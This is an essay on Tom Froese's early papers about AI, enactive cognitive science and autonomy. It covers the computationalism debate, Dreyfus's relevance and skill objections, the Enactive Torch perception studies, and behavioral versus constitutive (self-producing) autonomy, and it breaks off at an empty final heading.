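# Tom Froese's Early Papers on Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy and Enactive Cognitive Science

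## Froese's 2007 papers and the dispute they entered

In 2007 Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Sussex in England, wrote or co-wrote several papers on what people can learn about minds by building artificial agents. These agents are robots or simulated creatures that sense their surroundings and act on them. Cognitive science combines psychology, philosophy, neuroscience, linguistics and artificial intelligence, and its mainstream view was that the mind is a kind of computer. Froese sided with a minority who thought this was the wrong model. They based their account of the mind on living bodies acting in their surroundings, and some of them, including Froese, also wanted researchers to examine their own experience as part of the science.

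Froese came to the subject from engineering and earned a master's degree in computer science and cybernetics in 2004. By 2007 he belonged to two Sussex centers, one for computational neuroscience and robotics and the other for cognitive science. He is now an associate professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, where he heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit, according to OIST's page *Tom Froese*. The dispute over minds and computers was already old at Sussex by 2007. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, from the same series of Sussex reports, had argued that cognition is not computation.

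### Four accounts of cognition

In *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, Froese (2007) sorted the rival accounts into four groups and discussed them roughly in the order they arose.

Cognitivism is the oldest, and Froese considered it still the mainstream when he wrote. Cognitivists treat the mind as a digital computer and thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Their standard example is abstract problem solving, in which a central reasoner works out what to do and the body then does it. Froese traced the view to the founders of AI in the late 1950s, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and to the linguist Noam Chomsky.

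Its best-known statement is the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis, which Newell and Simon (1975) proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By a symbol they meant a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure, which they called an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this description.

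If symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence, anything that shows it, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. If they are sufficient, someone could organize any large enough symbol system to show it. The standard for "general" was human action, meaning behavior that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

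Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and they insisted that only evidence could decide it. They also regarded every new machine and program as an experiment. So the critics of cognitivism were not the first to propose studying minds by building things. Froese and Ziemke (2009) acknowledge in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that many researchers in the symbolic tradition had worked by the principle of "understanding by building" since the 1950s, though by the 2000s most of their successors cared more about useful products than about explaining minds.

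Connectionists, who became prominent in the early 1980s, replaced the cognitivists' symbols and rules with networks. In these networks, many simple units, loosely modeled on neurons, pass activity to one another along connections of varying strength. The whole pattern of strengths holds what the network has learned, and no single unit has to represent a chair or a friend. According to Froese, working in parallel should make the units more efficient, and spreading a process over many units should make it more robust. He adds that connectionist theories are often more biologically plausible.

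The embodied-embedded approach dates from the early 1990s. Cognitivist systems, which Froese and others call GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), did well in simplified worlds but badly in real settings, where what matters changes with context. The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded by building robots that had no central model of the world. Layers of simple behaviors connected their sensors to their motors, and the robots carried their power and computing on board. Other researchers later developed evolutionary robotics, in which artificial selection over many generations, rather than an engineer, shapes the robot's controller. In Froese's account, this work shares the claim that cognition arises from brain, body and surroundings acting together.

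The dynamical hypothesis, a more theoretical strand of the same approach, holds that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. The philosopher Tim van Gelder put it forward in 1998. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together over time, each affecting the others, usually in a way that differential equations can describe. The psychologist Scott Kelso's work on finger movements is an example. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep them either in step or in opposition. As they speed up, the opposed pattern becomes unstable, and eventually only the in-step pattern remains. Kelso and his coworkers described this with one equation for one quantity, the relative phase of the two fingers, and nothing in the equation corresponds to a stored instruction for when to switch.

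Enactivism began inside the embodied-embedded movement, with *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Froese thought it had become distinct by 2007 because enactivists had also put the autonomy of living agents and lived experience at the center of cognitive science. In their view, an organism's surroundings mean something to it because it keeps itself in existence by its own activity. They relate mind to body at the levels of bodily self-regulation, sensorimotor interaction with the world, and interaction with other people.

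AI's place in this movement was uncertain. Varela, Thompson and Rosch had welcomed Brooks's robots as a fully enactive kind of AI, which Froese thought a little overenthusiastic. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), which Froese treats as a successor to their 1991 book, did not list AI among the disciplines it drew on. Froese was asking what AI could do for enactivism when Thompson, one of enactivism's founders, had found little use for AI.

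Crossing a crowded room illustrates the differences. Suppose a woman at a party wants to reach a friend on the other side. A cognitivist explains her crossing by what happens in her head before each move. On this account, she uses her senses to build a description of the room, including where the guests, a table and her friend are. She searches possible sequences of steps for one that gets her to her friend, then sends the commands to her legs. If someone steps into her path, she updates the description and plans again.

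A connectionist explains walking without the explicit description. In this view, years of walking have tuned the connections in the walker's brain so that activity from her eyes produces suitable commands to her muscles. The explanation still runs from input to output, with the thinking in between.

On an embodied-embedded account, much of what gets her across the room happens outside her head. Each step changes what she sees, which in turn affects her next step. Researchers call this cycle the sensorimotor loop. She can turn her shoulders to fit through a narrow gap, and guests move as she comes near. A few simple tendencies, such as heading for the friend and veering away from anything that gets too close, might be enough to get her across without a mental map of the room.

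An enactivist accepts the loop but thinks it leaves out why anything in the crossing matters to the woman. A gap between two guests is a way through only for someone who is trying to get somewhere, and a collision is bad only for someone it can hurt. A wheeled robot could run much the same loop with nothing at stake. The enactivist wants to know what about the woman's organization as a living being makes the gap and the collision matter to her. On this view, she should also be able to learn to describe with some precision what the crossing is like.

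### Where Froese drew the line

Froese draws the main division between connectionism and the embodied-embedded approach, which puts most connectionists on the same side as the cognitivists they had criticized. Both camps accept computationalism, the view that cognition is computation over internal representations, though cognitivists take the representations to be symbols and connectionists take them to be patterns distributed across a network. Froese argues that both still picture cognition as information processing in the head that turns inputs into the right outputs for a given problem.

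Connectionists had contested one of Newell and Simon's two claims, that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence, but not the broader idea that intelligence is some kind of computation. If someone built a network with general intelligence and no analysis could reveal a symbol system in it, the network would refute the first idea but not the second, which was Froese's target.

Froese quotes Thompson's claim that connectionists and cognitivists disagreed only about the nature of computation and representation, and he cites a later book by Wheeler in support. Both men advocated the alternatives. Committed cognitivists saw a deeper divide. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that a connectionist network, unless it merely implements a symbol system, does not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. For them, giving up symbols meant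 giving up the explanation of reasoning. Froese does not deny this difference in his classification, but he ranks it below the question of whether cognition happens in the head or across brain, body and world. A reader who cares most about how people reason could fairly rank them the other way.

Froese's verdict covers most connectionism but not all of it. He says that the embodied-embedded camp kept the connectionists' interest in self-organizing systems, and many evolutionary roboticists use small neural networks as controllers. Work with neural networks is computationalist if the researcher explains behavior by what the network computes, rather than by what the network, the body and the surroundings do together. Work with robot bodies can be computationalist too. Froese and Ziemke later defined computationalist AI to include some embodied approaches, along with much AI that works without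 symbols.

This decision matters more now than it did in 2007. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionist techniques have become very widely used, though few of their users call themselves connectionists. By Froese's criterion, a neural network that converts inputs into outputs belongs to the orthodoxy, however well it performs.

Froese called the movement away from computationalism a "paradigm shift," a phrase that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made popular. Kuhn meant a scientific revolution, in which one framework replaces another and the standards for judging theories change with it. In a footnote, Froese sets aside the question of whether cognitive science was going through such a revolution. He uses the phrase for a major change in experimental practice and focus, which is much easier to show and can happen while the old mainstream remains in place. But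 he also argues that neither philosophy nor experiment could settle the dispute, because researchers read the evidence through assumptions they already hold. That argument brings him closer to Kuhn than the footnote suggests.

### The papers and their occasions

Froese contributed *On the Role of AI*, a Sussex technical report of June 2007, to the proceedings of a summit marking the fiftieth anniversary of artificial intelligence. He considers how far AI research has helped the rivals of computationalism and what else they would need to displace it.

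*Autonomy*, a second report from the same month, is about the meaning of that word. In it, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) distinguish a system's ability to behave independently from its ability to produce and maintain its own identity. Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo worked at the same two Sussex centers as Froese, and the three wrote for researchers in artificial life, who try to understand living systems by synthesizing lifelike ones. The ideas had already been discussed, and they thank the participants in a workshop on modeling autonomy, held in San Sebastián that March, and in a Sussex seminar called Life and Mind. The paper went into the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Life, which met in Lisbon in September.

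In November Froese turned to human perception, working with Adam Spiers of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In *Toward a Phenomenological Pragmatics of Enactive Perception*, Froese and Spiers (2007) argue that scientists who study what it is like to perceive through an artificial device should learn to use the device themselves. Their term "phenomenological pragmatics" refers to this approach, in which researchers train themselves to examine and describe their own experience. They presented the work at a conference on enactive interfaces in Grenoble, along with the Enactive Torch, a cheap device of their own. The user points it at an object and feels a vibration in the hand that varies in strength with the object's distance. Froese's unit in Okinawa still experiments with a version of it.

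Froese and Spiers used "enactive" more broadly in the November paper than Froese had in the June one. In June, Froese suggested that the philosopher Alva Noë's work on perception might fit better under the embodied-embedded heading, since Noë was less concerned with autonomous agency or lived subjectivity. In November, Froese and Spiers called Noë's approach enactive because it treats perception as dependent on action, though they acknowledged that it differs from Varela's in important ways.

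Froese wrote the longest of the early papers, *Enactive artificial intelligence*, with Tom Ziemke of the University of Skövde in Sweden. They ask what an artificial system would need in order to have goals of its own, and they propose two design principles for building such a system. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript on August 3, 2007, within about two months of the June reports. Froese and Ziemke submitted a revised version in December 2008, and the article came out in 2009. Where it goes beyond the June papers, the dates alone do not establish whether Froese already held the view in 2007 or reached it during the revision.

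## Why argument and AI experiments could not settle the dispute over computation

Froese did not expect enactivists to displace computationalism by arguing better or by building better robots. In the June paper on AI, Froese reached that conclusion in five steps:

1. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Martin Heidegger, had raised two serious objections to computationalism, one about context and one about skill.
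2. Computationalists can reject the premises of both objections, so philosophical argument ends in a stalemate.
3. AI researchers can try out the rival views in machines, and their results seemed to favor Dreyfus.
4. Computationalists can interpret those results through their own assumptions, so experiment ends in a stalemate too.
5. Enactivists therefore need a disciplined practice of examining experience more than they need better AI.

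### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

Heidegger held that people normally meet things as parts of a situation that already matters to them. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, uses his own computer as an example. He is using it in his office to write a paper, which is part of being an academic. His son also plays games on computers, so the computer is connected with how much gaming a good parent should allow, and from there with football training on Saturdays. Writing down all such connections would be an enormous and perhaps endless job.

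Dreyfus argued from holism that a programmer who describes a situation to a computer breaks it into separate facts and so strips away the context that made them matter. The programmer then tries to restore their relevance with further rules, but Dreyfus wrote, in a passage that Froese quotes, that "the predicates that must be added to define relevance are just more meaningless facts."

Dreyfus considered a program that has to find the eyes in a picture. The program has detected two dots, and it can label them as eyes if it has identified them as part of a face. To find the face, it has to separate the hair and the outline of the head from shadows and highlights. That would be easier if it had already classified the picture as a domestic scene, where faces are likely. But it has to recognize a domestic scene by its features too, and it needs some basis for selecting the people rather than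 the clouds. Each rule for recognizing a context applies to features that only a wider context can mark as relevant, so the program never reaches a starting point.

This regress could support a conclusion about performance, that a program built this way will not find the eyes. It could also support a conclusion about meaning, that even if the program found them, "eye" and "face" would mean nothing to it, because it would only have more facts of the same kind. Froese relies on both conclusions without separating them.

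The objection from skills concerns know-how. A skilled person comes into a situation ready for what normally turns up there. In Wheeler's example, a driver with a punctured tire sees damaged equipment that has interrupted a journey, rather than a lump of rubber with a certain mass. Dreyfus thought it hopeless to reduce this readiness to formal rules that pair inputs with outputs.

Froese found both objections powerful but doubted that they could change anyone's mind. A person who believes that wholes reduce to their parts has no reason to grant that a part has meaning only within a whole. Computationalists, in turn, cannot prove that a machine could create significance by combining elements that have none. Froese concluded that the embodied-embedded camp probably needed a strong philosophical position but could not win with that alone.

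Froese may have given up on argument too early. Dreyfus's regress starts from the computationalist's own assumption that a system recognizes contexts by applying rules to features, so even a computationalist who rejects holism has to explain where the regress stops. One possible answer is that a system could identify the eyes, the face and the room together, with each guess supporting the others, so that it never has to identify the widest context first. Whether a machine can do this is partly an engineering question.

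### AI as a test

Van Gelder on one side and Newell and Simon on the other had already agreed to let research decide the dispute. Froese added in a footnote that AI results are arguably not empirical in the way that results in the natural sciences are, which probably weakens their influence outside the field. Still, someone can test whether a theory is coherent by building a machine based on it.

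Two difficulties in symbolic AI seemed to support Dreyfus. One was the frame problem, which first arose for researchers who used formal logic to describe the effects of actions. If a robot moves a cup, the programmer has to state what changes and also, somehow, everything that stays the same. Philosophers later broadened the term. Wheeler uses it for the difficulty of explaining how any mechanical system can be sensitive to what is relevant in a changing context. He argues that rules of thumb do not remove the difficulty, because the system would still need a way to choose the right rule for the situation.

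The commonsense knowledge problem is the difficulty of supplying a machine with what everyone knows. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, traces the problem through the work of Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders. In 1973 Minsky proposed storing knowledge of stereotyped situations, such as a child's birthday party, in structures with slots for the details and default entries for what is normally expected. He soon observed that even a minimal system would have to know about causes, time, purposes, places and more. Other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did well in "microworlds," such as a world of simple blocks, and hoped to combine these into something like the real world. The Dreyfus brothers replied that business or the theater makes sense only against a background of common human concerns. They argued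 that a microworld lacks this background and that researchers could not build it from pieces that presuppose it.

Dreyfus took the record as a vindication. He was still arguing from it a decade later in his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), where he measured AI against Alan Turing's prediction that a machine would pass for a human by 2000. Wheeler added positive evidence in a 2005 book that Froese cites. He argued that the growing success of embodied robots supported Heidegger, because the experimenters treated cognition as activity that spans brain, body and world. His 2008 paper proposes a way to deal with the frame problem. Within a single context, a robot could rely on special-purpose links between sensing and acting, which would leave it little to sort through. To cope with new contexts, it would need parts that continuously influence one another.

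Yet the mainstream did not change its position. Wheeler explained that researchers can always treat a practical problem as temporary and solvable with more work, and he thought further evidence would eventually settle the matter. Froese disagreed, arguing that more data can help people who already share a framework, but people choosing between frameworks have to interpret the data from within one of them.

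In Froese's view, assumptions affect even what a researcher accepts as data. He illustrates this with the fossil record, in which long periods of little change alternate with layers of rapid change. A biologist who believes that evolution is gradual will dismiss the pattern as noise, while one who believes that evolution proceeds in bursts will count it as evidence.

The example is too weak for his argument. A gradualist who blames gaps in the record is predicting that more complete fossil sequences will show gradual change. If they repeatedly fail to, that explanation becomes less plausible. So prior assumptions can delay the effect of evidence for a long time without blocking it forever.

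Froese's position is also in tension with his other main claim, that AI results had significantly influenced the move away from computationalism. If people see the significance of a result only when they already hold the right assumptions, it is hard to see how robots changed anyone's mind. Froese answers that evidence is necessary for a successful shift but not sufficient, and that research can influence how people interpret the world without fully determining it. This is consistent, but it brings him close to Wheeler, who could accept all of it and still recommend more experiments. Evidence never strictly compels scientists to accept a theory, yet many fields settle their disputes, so Froese needed a reason to think that cognitive science was less able to do so.

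### Experience as the missing evidence

Froese believed that phenomenology, the disciplined description of experience as a person lives it, offered a way to settle the dispute. Heidegger's claims came from phenomenology, but mainstream cognitive scientists had discussed them as philosophy or looked for their consequences in robots, and had hardly ever checked them against experience in a sustained way. Froese wanted phenomenological pragmatics, with its trained self-observation, to become one of the field's ordinary methods.

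He took part of this idea from three Sussex colleagues, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (2007), they discuss the philosopher Hans Jonas's claim that a living being is concerned with its own existence. They say that argument will not persuade readers who cannot see this in their own case, and that enactivism must therefore include "an element of personal practice." Froese admitted that researchers also have to interpret reports of experience from some point of view, which seems to lead to the same stalemate. But he went further than his colleagues, arguing that researchers have to change how they attend to their experience to produce such reports, and that this changes how they understand things.

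Enactivism recommends training in phenomenology, but Froese conceded that practicing phenomenology does not commit anyone to enactivism. He hoped only that practitioners might better understand why they prefer one framework to another. This hope is reasonable, but it leaves him with a dilemma. Unless the training tends to make people enactivists, it is unclear how it would help enactivists displace the mainstream. But if it does tend to convert them, critics could ask whether the trainees have discovered something or merely absorbed their teachers' vocabulary.

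In *Philosophical Foundations of AI*, a chapter in the same anniversary volume as Froese's paper, Vernon and Furlong also trace the divide to philosophical commitments, but they draw a different lesson. They point out that enactive systems with language might well reason with symbols, and that cognitivists now admit the importance of bodies, so neither symbols nor bodies can mark the boundary. They think cognitivists wrongly suppose that a mind recovers a single ready-made reality, when each cognitive system makes sense of its world through its own history of interaction. They conclude that researchers should build different machines, with bodies whose form can change through the system's own activity. They use phenomenology as a foundation for engineering but do not ask engineers to practice it, so a reader can accept much of Froese's account of the divide without accepting his remedy.

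### The Enactive Torch

In November 2007 Froese and Spiers applied the remedy to one dispute. Since the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues had been building devices that turn a camera's image into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. With practice, blind or blindfolded users could find objects, read text and tell people apart. They also reported that the stimulation seemed to come from in front of the camera, although the vibrators were on their backs.

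Philosophers disagreed about what using the device is like. Alva Noë thought the experience was at least somewhat like vision. Ned Block suggested that it might be spatial perception by way of touch, and Jesse Prinz guessed that users feel vibrations and automatically infer where things are. Charles Lenay and his colleagues proposed that it was an entirely new sense. All of them could fit the published reports to their own views. Froese and Spiers found no sign that any of them had used the device, and Prinz openly said that he had not.

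Froese and Spiers blamed a method that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls heterophenomenology. The investigator records what subjects say and do, works out what they believe about their experience, and does not judge whether those beliefs are right. Froese and Spiers objected that investigators cannot stand outside experience, because investigating is itself something conscious people do, and nobody could understand a report of seeing without knowing something of what perception is like. They compared a strict version of the method to a rule that only people blind from birth may study vision.

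Dennett had anticipated much of this. Froese and Spiers cite as a concession his remark that good scientists try out their own apparatus. But in *Who's On First?* (2003), Dennett goes on to say that scientists must then confirm what they noticed through controlled experiments on subjects who do not know what to expect. In his view, a researcher's conviction about her own experience needs explaining, but other scientists should not presume it is true. Froese and Spiers also say that the method excludes communication with subjects, but Dennett describes subjects who make suggestions and tell the experimenter what the experience is like.

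Dennett's model is the research on mental rotation. People who judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles say that they turn one of the drawings in their mind. The psychologist Roger Shepard tested this by timing their answers. He found that response times rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Critics could still propose other mechanisms, but the subjects' account now had independent support. Dennett was open to training subjects to describe their experience better. He worried more about whether their reports could be trusted, because an experimenter and a subject can unwittingly talk each other into beliefs that do not survive a proper test.

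The Enactive Torch was meant to let researchers check such reports for themselves. It turns distance into a single vibration, which gives the user far less information than a camera does. Froese and Spiers say that users can detect obstacles almost at once and can locate an object such as a lamppost after about 10 minutes. After about an hour, one of them found that corners and open doors had acquired distinctive patterns, which he described as "touching objects out there." He also felt resistance in his wrist when he swept the device across nearby objects.

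Froese and Spiers predicted that these experiences would depend on the user's own movement. If someone played back the vibrations from an earlier trial, users would receive the same signals but could not make sense of their surroundings. They say that initial trials, after about 30 minutes of training, suggested this. They do not say how many people took part at any stage, and they describe no control group. The richest observation, made after an hour, came from an author who had theoretical reasons to expect it. By Dennett's standard this is a pilot study, and Froese and Spiers called for more research.

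Froese later helped run a stricter experiment. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out that playback tests change two things at once. A user who receives recorded signals loses control over them, and the signals also stop matching the user's movements. Either change could explain the confusion. The new experiment removed the mismatch. Two blindfolded people sat on opposite sides of a box, each with a hand on a torch, and both torches were attached to one sliding bar. One person moved the bar while the other let it move their hand, so both made nearly the same movements and felt the same vibrations. They had to judge which of two objects was wider, one 5 centimeters and the other 8.

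Across 35 pairs, the researchers found no significant difference between the active and passive participants in accuracy or confidence. This gives no support to the enactive idea that control over movement is part of what makes perception possible, though it does not prove that such control is irrelevant. Several participants said afterward that they had counted how long each vibration lasted and compared the totals. They had solved the problem without perceiving width, and the researchers could not have learned this from the scores alone. Froese was right that researchers have to find out what people experience during these tasks, but here they did so by asking untrained volunteers, which Dennett's method allows.

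### Neural networks and the argument from failure

In 2007, AI's record still appeared to favor Dreyfus. Today large neural networks answer everyday questions about people and objects, interpret photographs like the one in his example, and take on open-ended work such as writing and repairing software. They make mistakes, but programmers don't have to list in advance which facts are relevant to each situation. In Froese's classification, these networks are on the orthodox side.

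Symbolic systems failed at common sense, but it no longer follows that computation is the wrong way to get it. The researchers who called the difficulties temporary were right about computation, although most of the progress came from networks that learn from examples rather than from longer lists of handwritten rules.

Dreyfus's own position survives this better than Froese's use of it. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus treated neural networks as a holist approach to AI that symbolic researchers had pushed aside too soon, and suggested that common sense might well require pattern recognition. On their view, the success of networks counts against cognitivism and partly in favor of holism, whereas in Froese's scheme it counts as a success for the orthodoxy. That success challenges Wheeler more than the Dreyfus brothers, because he said that connectionists too had mostly avoided the frame problem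 by working in restricted worlds. But his preferred test was a robot acting in changing physical surroundings, and a model that only answers questions has not been tested that way.

The argument about meaning is separate from the question of what AI can do. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, treats the frame problem both as a practical difficulty for AI and robotics and as a challenge to computational accounts of the mind. An engineer might overcome the practical difficulty without answering the challenge. A network that correctly labels the eyes in a picture has done what Dreyfus's imaginary program could not do, but a critic can still deny that the eyes mean anything to the network. Froese (2011), in *Breathing new life into cognitive science*, makes a similar point about his laptop, which stores and processes information without understanding it or caring that it does not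 understand.

Neither the earlier failures nor the better performance since then settles that claim. It still depends on the premise that elements without significance cannot produce significance in combination, which computationalists can deny now as they could in 2007. Froese allowed in 2011 that the right algorithms might eventually solve the problem. He also described the commonsense and frame problems as forms of a single problem of meaning, which makes his position harder to defend now. If the machines' trouble with common sense was evidence that they lacked meaning, their success with it should be some evidence to the contrary.

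## Two meanings of autonomy: behaving independently and producing oneself

One of the main goals of artificial life is to build autonomous agents. In their June 2007 paper, Froese and colleagues complained that researchers could not judge their progress toward this goal because they had never agreed on what "autonomous" means. Nobody could say whether the agents of 2007 were more autonomous than those at the first European Conference on Artificial Life, more than ten years earlier.

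Most uses of the word "autonomy" share the idea of self-governance, which comes from its Greek roots for "self" and "law." Froese and colleagues sorted these uses by whether a writer was interested in how a system behaves or how it is organized.

### Independent behavior

Behavioral autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the environment, regardless of who or what fixed the system's identity. An organism establishes its own identity, but a designer can decide what counts as the robot and what the robot is for. Froese and colleagues found three versions of this idea.

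Engineers usually call a system autonomous if it works without human help. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer required agents to function without human intervention, supervision or instruction. All organisms meet this requirement almost trivially, and so do many machines, including ones whose designers scripted every response in advance. Some writers use the term even more loosely, such as Stan Franklin, whose usage covers a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars.

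Other researchers linked autonomy to goals. Randall Beer called any embodied system autonomous if it was designed to satisfy internal or external goals by its own actions over a long period of interaction with its environment. Because the goals can be external, a robot that pursues its designer's goals qualifies. Franklin said that even a thermostat has an overriding concern, namely what to do next. Froese and colleagues thought readers should generally take such talk of goals and concerns as loose metaphor.

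A third group emphasizes robust and flexible behavior. For Tim Smithers, autonomous systems reliably perform particular tasks in real environments. This idea owed much to the practical failures of GOFAI, but its supporters often left "stability" and "flexibility" undefined, so it was unclear how much of either a system needed. Froese and colleagues warned that criteria this easy to meet could make the concept of autonomy meaningless.

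### Self-production

Constitutive autonomy is a system's production and maintenance of its own identity. The idea comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela and another Chilean biologist, Humberto Maturana, developed in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components, and it meets two conditions:

1. The components continuously regenerate the network that produces them.
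2. The components make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain where they exist.

A living cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism makes the enzymes that drive it and replaces them as they break down. The metabolism also makes the membrane, which holds the reacting chemicals together and separates the cell from its surroundings. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays, and if the membrane bursts, the chemicals disperse and the reactions stop.

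Varela wanted an account of autonomy that would also cover systems that do not manufacture their own parts. In 1979 he proposed that every autonomous system is organizationally closed, which again involves two conditions:

1. The processes form a network in which they depend on one another, recursively, for their generation and realization.
2. The processes make the system a recognizable unit in the space where they exist.

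He kept the circular dependence and the unity but dropped the requirement that the processes build and destroy physical components, so autopoiesis became one kind of organizational closure. Enactivists can therefore call a nervous system organizationally closed because its patterns of activity sustain one another, even though neurons do not make other neurons by firing. "Closed" refers to the circular dependence, so a closed system can still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, as a cell does when it feeds.

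On this account, existing robots are not autonomous. A robot vacuum cleaner does not make its motors or casing by cleaning floors. A factory made them, and they stay in one piece when the robot is switched off. Varela nevertheless believed that if his theory of life was right, people could in principle build autopoietic systems at will. He saw whether to do so as an ethical question.

One way researchers have tried to produce autopoiesis, or self-production, is by computer simulation. This work began in 1974, when Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a simulation of a minimal cell. In it, a catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, the links join into a chain around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, point out that the model's essential catalysts came from outside the system,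 so the model fell short of the theory it was meant to illustrate. Some theorists doubt that any simulation could be truly autopoietic, but Froese and colleagues thought such models at least clarified the idea.

Since the early 1990s, other researchers have worked on chemical autopoiesis, trying to create simple models of cellular life in the laboratory. Chemists avoid the question of whether a simulated cell is a real one, but real molecules are difficult to work with in practice. Froese and colleagues hoped that this research, together with increasingly realistic simulations, would show how autonomous systems arise spontaneously, without an experimenter defining their identity in advance.

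### Two dimensions of one concept

The behavioral tests count almost everything as autonomous, while the constitutive definition excludes most of what artificial-life researchers build. Froese and colleagues proposed keeping both as two dimensions of autonomy and treating them as related aspects of life. They followed the philosopher Margaret Boden, who had argued that autonomy has several dimensions and many gradations.

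They expected dynamical systems theory to help measure the behavioral dimension. Kelso had suggested using relaxation time, the time a system takes to return to a state after a disturbance, as a measure of stability. Suppose a robot follows a wall at a set distance, and x is its deviation from that distance. If it corrects itself in proportion to the error, then dx/dt = −kx, where k is the strength of the correction. The deviation shrinks exponentially, and the relaxation time, 1/k, is how long it takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. A robot with k = 0.5 per second has a relaxation time of 2 seconds, and one with k = 2 per second has a relaxation time of 0.5 seconds. If someone pushes both robots 10 centimeters off course, after 2 seconds the first is still 3.7 centimeters off, while the second is about 2 millimeters off.

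The second robot is more stable, but not necessarily more autonomous. When a system is about to switch between patterns of behavior, as in Kelso's finger movements, k approaches zero and the relaxation time grows. A long relaxation time can therefore indicate either poor control or a useful change about to happen. The measure makes "stability" precise, but it does not make the behavioral test harder to pass, since even a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has a relaxation time.

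It is unclear whether the constitutive dimension of autonomy has degrees. Varela insisted that a system either is autopoietic or is not, and Froese and colleagues thought the same seemed to hold for his broader notion of closure. They also mentioned ways to treat the dimension as a matter of degree. Mark Bickhard defined autonomy as a system's active contribution to its own persistence, which comes in different kinds and degrees. For Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, a system is self-organizing when its activity generates at least one large-scale constraint on that activity, and autonomy is an open-ended process in which the system generates more and more such constraints.

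A droplet that makes its own membrane but gets its catalysts from a chemist is not autopoietic by Varela's definition. Barandiaran and Moreno could say that it is further along than a droplet that makes neither. The two views are compatible if closure is a threshold that systems can be nearer to or further from. Researchers on the origin of life need such a scale because they want to know how chemistry crossed that threshold. But a scale also needs a lower limit. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, note that a candle flame can recover from a small puff of air, but they do not consider it autonomous because it only reacts and cannot select among actions.

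Froese and colleagues did not score particular systems, but their definitions allow a rough placement of five:

| System | Behavioral autonomy | Constitutive autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled rover | Very low: an operator chooses its movements | None: people build and maintain it |
| Self-powered robot | Low to moderate: it acts alone, but its designers may have scripted its responses | None: carrying a battery does not produce the robot |
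| Evolved robot | Moderate: it may cope with disturbances in ways that nobody programmed | None: the experimenter defines the individual and the criterion of success |
| Simulated self-producing cell | Low: the 1974 cell repairs its boundary but does little else | Disputed: theorists disagree about whether a simulated cell can qualify |
| Living cell | Moderate to high: a bacterium can swim toward sugar | Full: it produces its components and its boundary |

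Froese and colleagues concluded that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behavior since the first conference. They also found that most research did not address how an agent's own operation could produce its identity or the limits within which it can survive, although more work on this was beginning.

Froese and colleagues also concluded that artificial-life researchers had an ethical duty to study constitutive autonomy. Boden had pointed out that what people learn from science about human autonomy affects how they see themselves and what they believe they can do. Without this research, Froese and colleagues thought, scientists would portray freedom as satisfying constraints set by someone else and would miss the creativity of open-ended self-realization.

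Boden's point is plausible, but Froese and colleagues cannot use it to explain human freedom by the self-production of cells, because a prisoner's cells produce themselves as well as a free person's do. At most, self-production is a precondition of human freedom, and they do not explain what else freedom requires. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) offers part of an explanation. Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals, and the paper proposes that goals belong to a system because its body constantly acts to keep itself stable. This could explain why a prisoner's goals are their own, but it does not explain what freedom the prisoner has lost.

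### Do the two dimensions belong together?

Froese and colleagues admitted that the relation between the two dimensions was still an open question. They cited Varela's claim that an organism's identity provides the point of reference for its interactions, but did not describe a mechanism. Many researchers separated the two dimensions. Beer, for example, modeled an agent's behavior and stipulated the conditions that would destroy it. Froese and colleagues observed that his agents were therefore constitutively autonomous only by definition. Beer called the separation somewhat artificial, because an animal's behavior is closely connected with the way it produces itself.

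Moreno and colleagues describe how a cell pumps ions across its membrane to avoid an osmotic crisis, in which water could rush in and burst it. The pumping takes energy, which comes from a chain of internal reactions, and those reactions can continue only if the cell stays intact. The pumping regulates the cell's exchange with its environment and is also one of the processes that keep the cell in existence. So in a cell, behavior and self-production depend on each other.

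The two dimensions have no comparable connection in a robot, where engineers can improve behavior indefinitely without bringing the machine any closer to producing itself. The 2007 framework therefore names two properties that occur together in organisms, but it does not show that they are aspects of a single property. Moreno and colleagues also criticize using the same circular definition for metabolism and the nervous system, because it hides the structural differences between them. Varela made this possible by dropping physical production from the definition, which also made it easier to argue that a computer could qualify.

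### Can a computer be organizationally closed?

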